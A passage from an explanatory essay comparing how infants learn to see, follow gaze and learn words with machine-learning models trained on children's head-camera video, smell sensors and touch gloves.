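The researchers filmed eight people moving objects between marked spots on a table. They trained the program on seven of them and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each person. Harari reports that 71 per cent of its estimates fell within 20 degrees of the correct direction. Two adults who judged the same small pictures of faces scored 70 and 81 per cent. The published test set contains 807 of the 887 original images, because the researchers removed those in which the program found no face or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees. Removing them probably raised both the program's and the adults' scores a little.

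In the test, the correct gaze direction was defined as the direction of the object that the person touched. Nobody measured where the eyes were pointing, so the test relies on the same assumption as the training, that people look at what they touch. The adults' scores suggest that this assumption usually holds.

The program also learned less about eyes than some descriptions suggest. Ullman's lecture slides for CBMM, a research centre based at MIT, describe it as mainly a model of head direction. The Weizmann Institute's *Seeing Like a Baby* reports that it could follow even a glance in which only the eyes moved, but that is less plausible given how small the faces were.

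An infant may also get fewer useful examples than the program, which can find a face anywhere in the frame. In *Why are you looking at me?*, adults watching an actor looked at the face about 70 per cent of the time when the actor only talked, but barely 20 per cent when the actor used both hands to make tea or perform magic tricks. If infants do the same, they will often be looking at the hands when they should be learning from the face. They could still see which way the head is turned from the corner of their eye, but it would be much harder to see where the actor's eyes are pointing.

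### Evidence that infants detect such events

Several findings suggest that infants notice events of this kind. They distinguish an object that makes another move from one that moves by itself, and they look especially long at hands handling things. By 10 to 12 months, when something is thrown into view, they expect a hand to have caused it rather than an inanimate object. They begin to follow other people's gaze at three to six months, relying first on the direction of the person's head and later on the eyes.

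These findings show that infants have the abilities the model needs, but not that they are born with a mover detector. Ullman and colleagues call the bias "innate or early acquired", and allow that infants might learn it from something simpler. Newly hatched chicks provide clearer evidence that a bias towards certain movements can be inborn, because they prefer things that move like animals before they have seen any. In a commentary in the same issue, Alan Yuille and Heinrich Bülthoff described the work as an example of action serving as an innate bias for visual learning.

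The model could be tested more directly by regularly showing young monkeys a mechanical device that moves objects. If the model is right, brain regions that respond to hands should come to respond to the device too, and infants with similar experience should expect the device to behave like a hand. An inborn template for the shape of a hand would not produce either result.

### Children who gained sight late

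Children who grew up almost blind provide a test of the gaze step. Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, studied Ethiopian children who had dense cataracts in both eyes from early infancy and had surgery at an average age of about 11. Before surgery they could make out a person's head but not the position of the eyes. Afterwards they could see stripes more than five times as fine, and all those who took part in the main experiment after surgery could tell when eyes moved.

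Each child touched the nose of a face on a screen. The head or the eyes then turned left or right, and 0.3 seconds later a balloon appeared on one side, which the child had to touch as quickly as possible. The turn did not predict where the balloon would appear. Even so, people who follow gaze automatically are faster when it appears on the side the face has turned to. The table shows how much faster each group was:

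| Group | Head turned | Eyes turned |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sight | 42 ms | 52 ms |
| Cataract surgery in infancy | 30 ms | 40 ms |
| Cataract surgery in late childhood | 60 ms | 1.5 ms |

The children who had surgery late followed heads at least as strongly as the others but did not follow eyes. Poor sight at the time of the test cannot explain this, because the children with normal sight saw pictures more blurred than anything the patients saw after surgery. When the researchers asked ten of the late-treated children to touch the balloon the person was looking at, all ten succeeded when the head turned, but only three succeeded when the eyes turned.

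Zohary and colleagues then ran the gaze model on blurred video. Even with a blur worse than most of the children had before surgery, more than 60 per cent of the detected mover events were real contacts between a hand and an object, and the model still learned to estimate gaze about as well as people do. A separate network, trained to identify blurred faces, could tell left-facing from right-facing heads 88 per cent of the time but was no better than chance at telling which way the eyes pointed. After further training on sharper faces, it identified the direction of the eyes correctly 72 per cent of the time.

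The model therefore explains how the children could have learned to follow heads before surgery. Three children tested before their operations did follow heads, which supports this explanation, though three is a very small sample. The model explains less well why the children failed to learn about eyes after surgery. They could now see eyes, and people around them were still picking things up, so they should have kept learning from mover events.

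To explain this, Zohary and colleagues suggest that the teaching mechanism works only early in life, or that the children no longer use it because head direction is usually a good enough guide to gaze. The children also looked at eyes less than other children, which would give the mechanism fewer examples to learn from. Any of these explanations is possible, but none follows from the 2012 model. A limited learning period is consistent with the case of a woman who had surgery at 12 and still judged gaze by the head alone 20 years later.

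The results also do not show that mover events were the teaching signal. A baby might instead learn to follow heads because it often finds something interesting where people are facing. If its sight were badly blurred, it would also learn about heads but not eyes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying how often infants see people handle objects while keeping the rest of their experience of faces the same.

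### Learning a simple concept before a harder one

In Ullman's model, a detector for one simple kind of event makes both hands and gaze easier to learn. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested whether learning a simple concept before a harder one reduces the data needed to learn the harder one. They adapted an experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. When the toys change places, infants expect the hand to reach for the same toy in its new place. They don't expect this of an inanimate object.

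Treger and Ullman made short sequences of pictures in which an actor, such as a girl or a suitcase, goes to one of two objects, which then swap places. Animate actors follow the object, while inanimate ones return to the same side. Two similar networks had to predict where the actor would go next, but only one received a label saying whether the actor was animate. With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached 100 per cent accuracy and the one without it about 80. With four times as many examples, the network without the label reached only 87 per cent. On actors that neither network had seen, the network with the label scored 100 per cent and the other 65.

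This large difference is not surprising, because the label reduces the task to two short rules. In a more informative later experiment, the researchers added two pictures to the start of each sequence, showing whether the actor moved by itself, and gave both networks the same pictures. One network first learned from 320 examples to classify actors by whether they moved by themselves, then learned the prediction task from 640 and was nearly perfect. The other learned the whole task at once and scored about 60 per cent with 640 examples, 74 with twice as many and 85 with the largest set.

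The researchers still helped the first network by deciding that self-propelled motion was worth learning separately. In an infant, an inborn bias could serve the same purpose. A program could also detect from the pictures alone whether an actor had moved, much as the mover detector does, so this step would not need human labels.

In a later version of the paper, Treger and Ullman gave a similar task to 200 adults and to eight large models that handle both pictures and text. The adults chose correctly 75 per cent of the time for animate actors and 81 per cent for inanimate ones. The models nearly always identified correctly whether an actor was animate, but five of the eight scored only 35 to 53 per cent at predicting what an animate actor would do, where chance is 50. However, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 85 and 88 per cent, above the adults for both kinds of actor. A model can evidently acquire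 this ability without learning concepts in the order infants do, so the argument for that order depends on how much less data a model needs when it follows it. The evidence that it needs less comes from simple scenes made of icons.

### What the model is given

Ullman and colleagues describe their model as learning "without any supervision". It had no labels for hands or gaze, but it used a ready-made face detector, and such detectors learn from pictures in which people have marked the faces. The gaze step and the body classifier both depend on this detector. Only the first hand classifier, which found 2 per cent of hands, works without it.

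Starting with a face detector is a reasonable shortcut in a model of infants, because newborns already look longer at face-like patterns and infants have months of experience with faces before they follow gaze. But a preference for top-heavy patterns is much cruder than a detector that locates the centre of a face in a cluttered room, so the model leaves out a substantial part of what infants learn. The objection is stronger for machine learning, because the system relies on human labels for faces.

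The researchers also designed many of the model's parts by hand, including the edge descriptions, the size of the cells and the way the body classifier links a face to a hand. Zohary and colleagues partly addressed this objection by replacing the edge descriptions in the gaze step with a neural network that learned its own features. They kept the mover detector and did not rebuild the hand classifiers this way.

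The stationary camera may be a bigger problem. The detector requires a cell to stay still for two seconds both before and after the event. An infant moves its eyes and head, and each movement shifts the whole image, so its brain would have to correct for these movements before it could detect a mover event this way. Even the videos of the adults' own hands came from a fixed camera beside the head.

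## Models trained on video from children's heads

A camera on a child's head swings and tilts whenever the child moves, so Ullman's mover detector would rarely work on such video. Other methods are less affected by the movement, and head cameras give researchers their closest record of what a child sees and hears. Researchers have used this egocentric video, recorded from the wearer's viewpoint, to test whether a model can learn what words mean from words paired with images, and how much it can learn from the images alone.

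### The recordings

SAYCam, the older of the two main collections, follows three children from about 6 to 32 months of age. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) report in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* that the families recorded about two hours a week, ideally one at a fixed time and one at a random time. The collection has more than 400 hours of video, 194 of them from a child known as S. The video is low-resolution and covers about 109 degrees horizontally and 70 vertically.

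BabyView, a newer and still growing collection, uses a camera with clearer sound and a taller picture, which is more likely to include the things people are talking about. The camera also has a sensor that records how the child's head turns. The 2025 release had 868 hours, mostly from 34 children aged about five months to three years, with some from a preschool. The 2026 release has 2,701 hours from 51 children. A child is awake for roughly 4,000 hours a year, so the 2026 release is equivalent to about eight months of one child's waking life.

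Most of the recordings were made in homes, and many of the families have high incomes. The cameras record sight and sound but not touch, smell or taste, and they show which way the child's head is pointing rather than exactly where the child is looking.

### Learning words from one child's video

Suppose a child hears "kick the ball" in the garden and "where's the ball?" in the living room. The surroundings differ, but the ball and the word "ball" appear together both times. Psychologists call learning from such repeated pairings cross-situational learning. Adults and children can do it in the laboratory, with a few clear pictures and invented words. Critics doubted it would work in a real home, where dozens of things are in view and people often talk about something else.

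In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from child S, aged 6 to 25 months. The video covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances that the child heard at the same time, then used contrastive learning to train a vision network and a language network to match each frame with its utterance. The vision network had already trained on the same child's video without labels.

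To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures and counted how often it chose the right picture. Guessing would score 25 per cent. One test used frames from the child's own video, and the other used photographs of unfamiliar objects on a white background.

| Model | Child's own video, 22 words | New photographs, 64 words |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the speech heard at the time | 61.6% | 34.7% |
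| Frames with speech from other moments | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The second row shows that the model learned from co-occurrence. The model in that row had the same frames and utterances as the one in the first, but without the original pairing it learned nothing about which word went with which picture. The third row shows that the model also needed a trained vision network.

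The model came within about five points of CLIP on the child's own video but did much worse on new photographs, where it scored above 50 per cent for only 16 of the 64 words. Some of these words were rare in the recordings. The child heard "ball" 481 times but "tricycle" only three times. The model had also learned what things looked like in one home, which does not always help it recognize them in studio photographs.

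One of the model's mistakes was to associate the word "hand" with sand, because people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. This resembles the earlier example of the blanket that smells of the mother.

Vong and colleagues also tested how much direct labels would have helped, by training a simple classifier, built on the same vision network, on a small share of the frames that people had labelled by hand. They estimated that one labelled frame is worth at least seven examples of a word in ordinary speech. Even so, their model shows that a learner can begin to connect words with things without built-in knowledge of what words are likely to mean.

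However, the model had a large advantage over an infant because it received written words, while an infant must find the words in continuous sound. Räsänen's review of early language learning excludes models that learn from text, because nobody can yet explain how infants would turn variable speech into fixed units like written words. Vong's team also used single frames, which suit nouns better than verbs, and trained the model on them many times in no particular order. They did not test whether the child's own actions helped the model learn, though a child who picks up a ball and looks at it makes the recording easier to learn from.

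### The same method with 40 times as much video

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the English-language part of BabyView's 2026 release, which contains 2,441 hours from 48 children and about 1.7 million pairs of frames and utterances.

To separate how much the result depends on learning to see from how much it depends on learning words, the researchers trained the vision networks first and then froze them, so that only the word representations and one connecting layer could still change. They used two sets of vision networks, both trained with DINOv3, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to respond consistently to different views of the same image. One set learned from about 1.7 billion images that people had selected from the internet, and the other from 9.7 million BabyView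 frames, taken at one per second.

The model chose the right photograph 81.6 per cent of the time in a test of 60 common objects when it used the largest internet-trained vision network. It scored far lower at every amount of data when it used vision learned from the children's video, but still scored above chance when it had many pairs to learn from.

Neither vision network used labels, so the gap cannot be due to labels. There were about 175 times as many internet images, and people had chosen them, whereas consecutive frames from a child's living room are often nearly identical. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the number of images and how much from their selection.

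The test photographs came from the internet, which might have favoured the network trained on internet images. Frank and colleagues therefore made a second test, with 82 kinds of object, from BabyView frames they had not used for learning words. The network trained on internet images still did clearly better.

They also checked whether the network trained on children's video could tell the test objects apart, and it matched photographs to the average picture of their category almost perfectly. A network can apparently distinguish a cup from a shoe on a white background but still fail at what word learning requires, which is picking out the cup on a crowded kitchen table while someone is talking about it.

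Given the same number of pairs, models trained on recordings from one or a few children did about as well as models trained on recordings from many. This supports Vong's choice to study a single child and suggests that the low scores in that study came partly from having so few hours of recordings.

### Most speech is not about what is in view

Frank's team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial AI model, to rate how strongly each utterance referred to something visible in its frame. Only 10 per cent did, according to its ratings. Two people checked a sample of 1,500 frames, and their judgements suggest the true figure is nearer 16 per cent. Some of these utterances, such as "look at that!", did not name the object.

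Training on only the 10 per cent of pairs that matched raised the best model's score from 81.6 to 88.8 per cent. Compared with training on the full set, leaving out those pairs lowered the score sharply, while leaving out an equal number of unmatched pairs, with similar nouns and sentence lengths, raised it slightly. Nearly everything the model learned about the test words therefore came from the matching pairs, which numbered about 172,000, or 70 for each hour of video.

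The 88.8 per cent shows how much irrelevant speech hurts the model's performance, but a child's experience alone could not produce that score, because Gemini selected the useful pairs and had been trained on vastly more text and pictures than BabyView contains. An infant would need its own way to recognise useful moments. It might use the direction of the speaker's gaze, and toddlers who are more sensitive to such social cues tend to learn words faster.

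An earlier study of BabyView, *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar figure by another method. It used CLIP to measure how well each utterance matched the frames recorded while it was spoken, across 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children. The study checked these scores by asking 80 adults to match utterances with frames, choosing from four options each time. The adults were right more often when CLIP's score was high.

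On average, 12.64 per cent of adults' utterances closely matched what was in view. "There's your green chair" is a typical match, while a remark about the cows the family would see in Ohio referred to nothing in the room. The rate ranged from about 8 to 16 per cent across families, and Tan and colleagues found little sign that it fell as children grew older.

These figures have errors in both directions. CLIP gave a high score to "Should I get you a fork?" because the scene was a kitchen, though no fork was visible. But it ignored the top and bottom of the picture, where the page of a book might be, and the researchers did not count an object that came into view a second after someone named it. Frank's team found that searching five seconds either side of each utterance helped somewhat, mainly with the internet-trained vision model. Both studies used the same growing collection of video from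 American families, so their agreement does not show that the figure holds elsewhere.

### Children start later and learn faster

Frank and colleagues compared their model with parents' reports of which words children know. To convert these reports into test scores, they assumed that a child answers correctly for a known word and guesses otherwise. A child who knows a fifth of the words would score 20 per cent plus a quarter of the remaining 80, or 40 per cent.

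One-year-olds know few of the test words, although they have been awake for more hours than the model's training data covers, but their knowledge grows very quickly during the second year. The model learned some words from very little data but improved more gradually. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48 per cent, partly because some of the words never occurred in its training data.

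Training on more hours of the same kind of pairing therefore does not reproduce the way children learn. Children's memory, attention and understanding of other people all improve in the second year, and any of these could explain why their learning speeds up. The model had no such improvements. It also ignored word order within an utterance and went through the data 20 times.

### A thousand days of speech

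Head cameras record a small sample of each child's life. For *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues instead put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day during the children's first thousand days. Eight of the children had enough processed data for modelling, with 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech recorded near each.

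The researchers trained a separate model for each child, using only sound. One part of each model learned to divide speech into units lasting 20 milliseconds or more, and another learned to predict the next unit. The model received the speech in the order the child had heard it. After each simulated day, it also trained again on earlier speech, which was more likely to come from recent days. This replay imitates how sleep is thought to strengthen memories.

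On average, the models learned units corresponding to 37.5 of the 39 speech sounds the researchers counted in English. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model could reliably predict its sounds in at least 15 places. By this measure, the models' vocabularies grew at nearly the same pace as the children's, with an average difference of 22 days.

Much of that agreement follows from how the researchers set up the models. They adjusted the rate of learning for each child using the age at which that child understood 50 words, and timed the start of effective word learning using the age at which the child knew half the words on a standard list. A model adjusted this way should match the child's timing fairly well even if it learns very differently. Also, for ages above 16 months, the comparison used estimates projected from earlier reports of what each child understood.

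The experiments that varied the amount of speech are more informative. For one child, a model that received 30 per cent of each day's speech learned only 80 of the 649 words on the list in two years, and one that received 10 per cent learned none. Replay mattered as much, since a model that heard everything once learned hardly any words and the best results required about 25 to 30 passes through each day's speech. With eight hours of speech a day, a brain would have to replay roughly 200 hours each night, which it could do only by replaying speech much faster than it had heard it.

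These models learned the sounds of words but not their meanings. A model counted as knowing the word "cup" if it could predict the word's sounds from the speech before it, and nothing connected the word with cups. The task was easier than an infant's in one respect, because the researchers replaced the noisy recordings with clean speech generated from transcripts. The results are good evidence that hearing alone can teach a learner to pick out familiar words, whereas Vong's and Frank's models were given words that were already separated.

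### Predicting the next moment from a few patches

In Frank's experiment, weak vision limited the model more than irrelevant speech did. Researchers had already found that standard self-supervised methods learn much less from children's video than from carefully chosen images. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) tried a different training task on BabyView's 868-hour release.

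Their model receives two frames from the same video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. Each frame is a grid of 1,024 small square patches. The model sees all of the first frame but only a random 10 per cent of the second, about 102 patches, and has to fill in the rest. Training minimises this quantity:

L = average of ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m)‖²

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, m is the set of visible patches from the second frame, and Ψ is the network that predicts the second frame. The double bars and the square mean that the loss adds up the squared differences in colour between the real and predicted pixels. It counts only the hidden patches, so copying the visible ones doesn't lower it.

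The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few patches from the second show how things have moved. If one patch shows the handle of a mug slightly further to the right, the model can infer that the rest of the mug has moved right too. If patches all over the picture have shifted together, the child's head has probably turned. The model therefore learns to separate camera movement from object movement, which Ullman's detector could not do.

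A few patches of the second frame contain most of the information about movement. In tests on 100 internet videos, showing the trained model 1 per cent of that frame reduced its error by 65 per cent compared with showing it none, and showing it 10 per cent reduced the error by 90 per cent.

### Finding an object with a small change

The trained model predicts pictures. To get a list of objects or a map of distances from it, Aw and colleagues change the input slightly and compare the model's predictions before and after the change.

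To find out where a point has moved, they add a small white dot to it in the first frame. They run the model with and without the dot, and the point has moved to where the two predictions differ most. To judge depth, they do the same with two pictures taken at the same moment from different positions, like the views from two eyes, because nearby points shift more between the views than distant ones.

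Finding a whole object takes several steps. Suppose the input is a photograph of a mug beside a book, and the question is which pixels belong to the mug:

1. The program selects a patch on the mug.
2. It constructs a second frame that is almost entirely hidden. The selected patch appears in it about 30 pixels to the right of its original position. The corners of the picture stay where they were, to show that the camera has not moved.
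3. The model fills in the hidden part. In the videos it trained on, the parts of an object usually moved together, so it predicts a picture in which the whole mug has moved right and the book has stayed still.
4. The program uses the white-dot method to measure how far each point has moved between the photograph and the prediction. Points on the mug have moved about 30 pixels, and points on the book have hardly moved.
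5. It marks the points that moved more than a set distance, then repeats the procedure in eight directions and combines the results.

The model outlines objects without being given examples of correct outlines. It treats things that move together as one object, a rule psychologists call common fate. The movement is simulated, so the method works on a still photograph.

### What the model learned from children's video

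The table compares the scores of the team's larger model, which has a billion connections, with the best scores from other kinds of model. The researchers score a predicted outline of an object by dividing the area it shares with the correct outline by the total area the two cover. If the outlines are the same size and each overlaps two-thirds of the other, the score is 0.5.

| Task | New model, 868 hours of children's video | New model, 7,000 hours of varied video | Best other model trained on the children's video | Best model trained with labels |
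|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames | 65.0% | 74.0% | 34.9% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is further away | 89.3% | 96.1% | 72.8% | 100% |
| Outlining objects | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Predicting what a hand's movement will do | 95% | 100% | 37% | not tested |

The model did slightly better on movement than the best specialised system that also saw only two frames. It did much better on depth than other models trained on the children's video. Its lead in outlining objects was tiny, and it disappeared when DINOv3 received pictures at twice the resolution and scored 0.52.

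Much of the improvement comes from how Aw and colleagues extract the answers. They retested the smaller of their two models with the method they used for the rival models, which works by finding patches with similar internal representations. Its score for following points fell from 61.6 to 52.6 per cent, and for outlining objects from 0.50 to 0.42, below DINOv3's. The training task mattered too. When the researchers hid 90 per cent of both frames instead of leaving the first one whole, the smaller model's accuracy at judging depth fell from 94.2 to 71.8 per cent.

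The physical test used 100 pairs of pictures in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. The model is given the first picture and the hand's final position, then predicts the rest of the second picture. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second picture than to the first, so an inaccurate prediction can pass. On a stricter measure of how well the predicted movement matched the real one, the model scored 98 per cent when the whole object moved with the hand and 83 or 84 per cent when one object was supporting another. The rival model's score of 37 per cent comes from comparing internal representations instead of pixels, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

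### One child's video, in order

Aw and colleagues then trained the model on 132 hours of video from a single child, aged 9 to 30 months. They report that on most tasks it did about as well as the model trained on all 868 hours. One home apparently contains enough variety for a model to learn about movement, depth and simple physical events.

They also trained it on the same child's video in a single pass, in order of age. They shuffled short clips within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day, but never across days. The model again performed about as well. This is encouraging, because training in sequence often causes catastrophic interference. However, objects move in much the same way in a child's ninth month as in its thirtieth, so later video reinforced what the model had learned earlier. Learning the names of farm animals one month and kitchen tools the next would be a harder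 test of forgetting.

The model works with only two frames at a time, and the researchers did not test whether it represents hidden objects as still existing, as Wood's chicks do. It also makes a single prediction, so when several outcomes are possible, it produces a blurred average of them. A small trial suggested that it predicts a heavy-looking object will push a light one but not the reverse. However, the researchers used only 12 scenes and did not score the results.

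Researchers also wrote the procedures for querying the model, with the dot, the moved patch and the fixed corners, so the model did not have to learn them. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, while experience supplies the knowledge they use. This would require less to be inborn than if infants started with knowledge of objects, but the experiments do not show that infants are born with such procedures.

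### Why sight alone went further

The results seem to conflict with the idea that the senses teach each other. A model trained on speech and sight together learned few words when it had learned to see from children's video. But a model trained on video without sound, from an earlier release of the same collection, learned a great deal about movement and objects, with no reflex to single out what mattered.

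Part of the explanation is that the next frame provides a much more frequent and reliable training signal than speech. In BabyView, someone speaks about once every five seconds, and only about one utterance in ten refers to something in view, so an hour contains roughly 70 useful pairs of speech and image. The same hour contains 108,000 frames, and each could provide more than 900 hidden patches to predict, or about 100 million in all. Most of these patches are nearly the same as others, so the difference in useful information is much smaller than the difference in counts. The next frame is still more reliable because it always shows what happened next, while a sentence may be about something out of view.

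The two models also learned different things. Frank's had to connect words with categories such as "cup", which requires grouping cups of many shapes and colours together. Aw's had to predict how a particular cup would move, which doesn't require relating it to other cups. Aw and colleagues did not test whether their model recognises categories or learns words, and Frank's team did not test whether theirs had learned how things move.

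Learning to predict pixels may not be the best way to prepare a network to identify objects. Shi and colleagues trained several vision networks on the video from child S, then added a simple classifier to each to identify 26 kinds of object. A network that had learned by filling in randomly hidden patches of video was right 59 per cent of the time. Using a more lifelike pattern, which hid the areas that fall in the eyes' blind spots and at the edge of vision, made little difference, giving 57 per cent. A network that had learned to respond consistently to altered copies of an image, as DINOv3 does, was right 73 per cent of the time.

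Aw's model might still help with learning words. If it can outline the mug on a crowded table, a word learner could compare the word "mug" with whole objects instead of with squares cut from the picture. Frank and colleagues note that learning words is easier for a child who expects them to name whole objects. Both methods could be used on the same recordings, with Aw's model finding the objects and Frank's learning their names.

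The word experiments also leave out the synchrony between speech and movement that infants in Gogate and Bahrick's study needed to learn their first links between words and objects. Transcripts don't record the rhythm of the voice and still frames don't show the object moving, so neither Vong's model nor Frank's could use this cue.

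## The senses and bodily signals missing from machine training data

Head cameras don't record smell, warmth or touch. They also leave out the link between the child's movements and what the child senses next, and bodily states such as hunger, which make some events matter more to the child than others. Machines are already highly capable without these signals, so a missing signal matters only if adding it would help a machine learn something it now learns badly, or learn from less data.

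### Smell

For *New York Smells* (2025), Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues carried an electronic nose and a camera through parks, libraries, dining halls and streets. In 60 sessions over two months, they collected 7,000 pairs of smells and pictures from 3,500 objects. Each of the nose's 32 sensors is made of a material that swells as it absorbs molecules, which changes its electrical resistance. No sensor responds to only one chemical, so a smell appears as a pattern across all 32. The researchers sampled the surrounding air for ten seconds before sampling the air close to each object, which helps a network separate the object's smell from the background.

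Researchers trained a smell network and a picture network together by contrastive learning, as others had done with sounds and pictures. The best version ranked 933 pictures by how well they matched a new smell. The right picture typically came 28th, compared with about 467th by guessing. A simple classifier built on one of the smell networks named the object correctly 20 per cent of the time, from 49 categories. The same kind of network trained directly on labelled smells scored 18 per cent, so training the network with pictures instead of labels did not reduce accuracy.

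This is good evidence that one sense can teach another, but here sight taught smell, while in infants the question is whether smell helps sight. Ozguroglu and colleagues ran tests only on smell, so they did not check whether the smells had made the picture network better at recognising pictures.

Smells also come from things the camera cannot see. Tsonis, Wang and Kalogeiton (2026), in *What Images Cannot Say*, had a model that handles pictures and text describe each scene and list what it probably smelled of. They then trained the smell network to match both the pictures and these descriptions. The right picture came in the top five 23 per cent of the time, a modest gain over the 20 per cent in their re-run of the earlier method. A model that has never smelled anything can guess what a metro entrance smells like because people have written about such places. Text therefore gives machines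 some second-hand information from the senses they lack, which may be one reason they manage so well without them.

### Heat, motion and touch

*ImageBind* (2023), by Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues at Meta, was an early attempt to add several senses to one model. It used pictures as the common link, training separate networks to match them with sounds, depth maps, thermal images, and readings from a motion sensor worn by the person filming. Because an existing model already matched pictures with text, ImageBind could match words with sounds without being trained on the two together.

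ImageBind's results were weaker for the less familiar senses. From heat images, it was right 63 per cent of the time about whether a person was present, where guessing would score 50. From motion readings, it was right 25 per cent of the time about which of 108 activities the wearer was doing, where guessing would score about 1. Girdhar and colleagues froze the picture and text networks during training, so the added senses could not improve how it processed ordinary pictures, and its scores on them were the same as those of the model they started from. A heat image is also still a picture, and quite unlike warmth felt on the skin.

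Touch is easier to record than smell, since people can wear sensors on their hands. For *OPENTOUCH* (2025), Song, Li and colleagues asked people to handle whatever they found in 14 everyday places while wearing camera glasses and a glove with 169 pressure sensors. They collected 5.1 hours of recordings and cut them into 2,900 clips. Then they trained networks to identify what the hand was doing, such as picking something up, and what kind of grip it was using:

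| Input | Action correct | Grip correct |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 40.3% | 57.5% |
| Touch | 31.6% | 57.1% |
| Video and touch | 32.7% | 65.5% |
| Video, touch and hand position | 37.3% | 68.1% |

Touch data improved the recognition of grips, which involve contact between hand and object. Adding it to video made the recognition of actions worse, perhaps because the network had too few clips to learn which touch readings to ignore. The gain on grips may be overstated, because the AI model GPT-5 labelled the clips using both the images and maps of the pressure on the glove, so the "correct" grips already depended partly on touch.

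Newer collections are larger or more complete. *EgoTac* (2026) uses gloves with 264 force sensors and covers more than 70 tasks, such as folding clothes and opening doors. *TouchAnything* (2026) records both hands and adds cameras on the wrists, because a head camera rarely sees the palm. Both projects aim to estimate touch from video, so they too measure success by how accurately they estimate touch.

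### Touch added to a child's video

*Making Sense of Touch from the Child's View for Contrastive Learning* (Whitton, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether touch helps a model learn to see. The researchers used SAYCam, the collection that includes the recordings of child S. Nobody had measured what the children felt, so the researchers inferred it from the video. People coded 2,000 short clips by action, object, body part and setting, for instance "manipulating, spoon, hand, eating". Gemini then coded the rest, which produced 264,000 examples of touch.

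The researchers sorted the codes into 256 groups and used only the group numbers, so that the model would not get words a baby would not have. They trained an image network to match each frame with the speech heard at the time, the touch group, or both. They then added a simple layer, trained with labels, and tested whether the model could pick a named object from four pictures.

On a hard version of this test, where the four objects were similar, touch raised the score from 51 to 57 per cent. An untrained network scored 43, so touch added nearly as much as speech had. On an easier version, touch raised the score only from 84 to 85. It tended to help more on the easier version when the model had received less speech, which fits the idea that touch matters most to a learner with little experience. Touch made no difference to counting.

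However, the codes contained the names of objects. If most frames in one group show a child holding a spoon, the group number works as a label for spoons, even though the word is hidden. The improvement may come from Gemini's ability to recognise a spoon, not from how a spoon feels. The touch-trained model also learned from 168,000 extra frames that had a touch code but no speech. A fairer test would leave object names out of the codes and give both models the same frames.

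### Children who lack a sense

People born without a sense of smell often do not find out until late childhood or their teens. If infants needed smell to learn to recognise faces, someone would probably notice the problem much earlier. Smell could still speed up this learning in the first months, as the Dijon experiments suggest, without affecting how well people eventually recognise faces.

Blindness has a clearer effect, as most blind children learn words later than sighted children. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* compared 36 children who had been blind from birth with 72 sighted children who knew the same number of words. Because of this delay, the blind children were 14 to 57 months old and the sighted ones 16 to 30 months. Blind children still learn words even though they never see what a speaker is pointing at.

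Some blind children have other disabilities too, which makes the cause of a delay hard to establish. In *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment*, a review of nine studies, Mosca, Kritzinger and van der Linde (2015) warned that specialists may have underestimated the effect of blindness because they tend to attribute these children's language difficulties to their other disabilities.

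Even a short loss of sight can affect what babies prefer to look at. Chen and Monroy describe a study of 14 premature babies whose eyes were covered for a week during light treatment for jaundice. Afterwards, their preference for face-like patterns was weaker than before the treatment, and weaker than that of 15 premature babies who were not treated.

Children can evidently develop much the same abilities in different ways, though sometimes more slowly. That makes it less likely that any one sense is essential for a machine. But this is only an analogy, because a blind child still has touch, smell, hearing, a moving body and people who adapt to the child, and most models have none of these.

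### The learner's own movement

When a baby turns its head, everything in view shifts. The baby's brain sent the command to turn and can feel the neck moving, so it can attribute the shift to the baby's own movement. A model trained on the same video receives only the shifting image. BabyView's motion sensor adds a record of the movement, but it cannot show whether the child turned or a parent turned the child.

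A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein shows that moving under its own power helps an animal learn to guide its movements by sight. They raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum, and its harness pulled a basket that carried the other, so the two saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as they neared a surface and to avoid a steep drop. The carried kittens did not, but they caught up within days once they could walk around in the light. The experiment does not show that the carried kittens were any worse at recognising what they saw.

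Chen and Monroy describe a study of human infants that comes closer to testing recognition. Researchers randomly assigned 30 six-month-olds who could not yet crawl either to practise in a wheeled walker or to a control group. The babies who practised became better at telling an object from its mirror image. Because the assignment was random, the practice probably caused the improvement. But babies in walkers also see a room from more places. Comparing them with babies whom an adult pushed around would show whether moving by themselves mattered.

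Children can make up for a slow start in movement, as they can with the senses. In Tajikistan, many babies spend long periods strapped into a cradle called a gahvora, which severely restricts their movement. They sit, crawl and walk later than international standards predict, but by the age of four or five their motor skills are comparable to those of American children. Researchers don't yet know whether the early delay affects their thinking or perception.

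Models can also learn a good deal from movements they do not control. Aw and colleagues' model and the networks in Wood's laboratory both did so from video, though the video had to contain movement.

### A simulated infant

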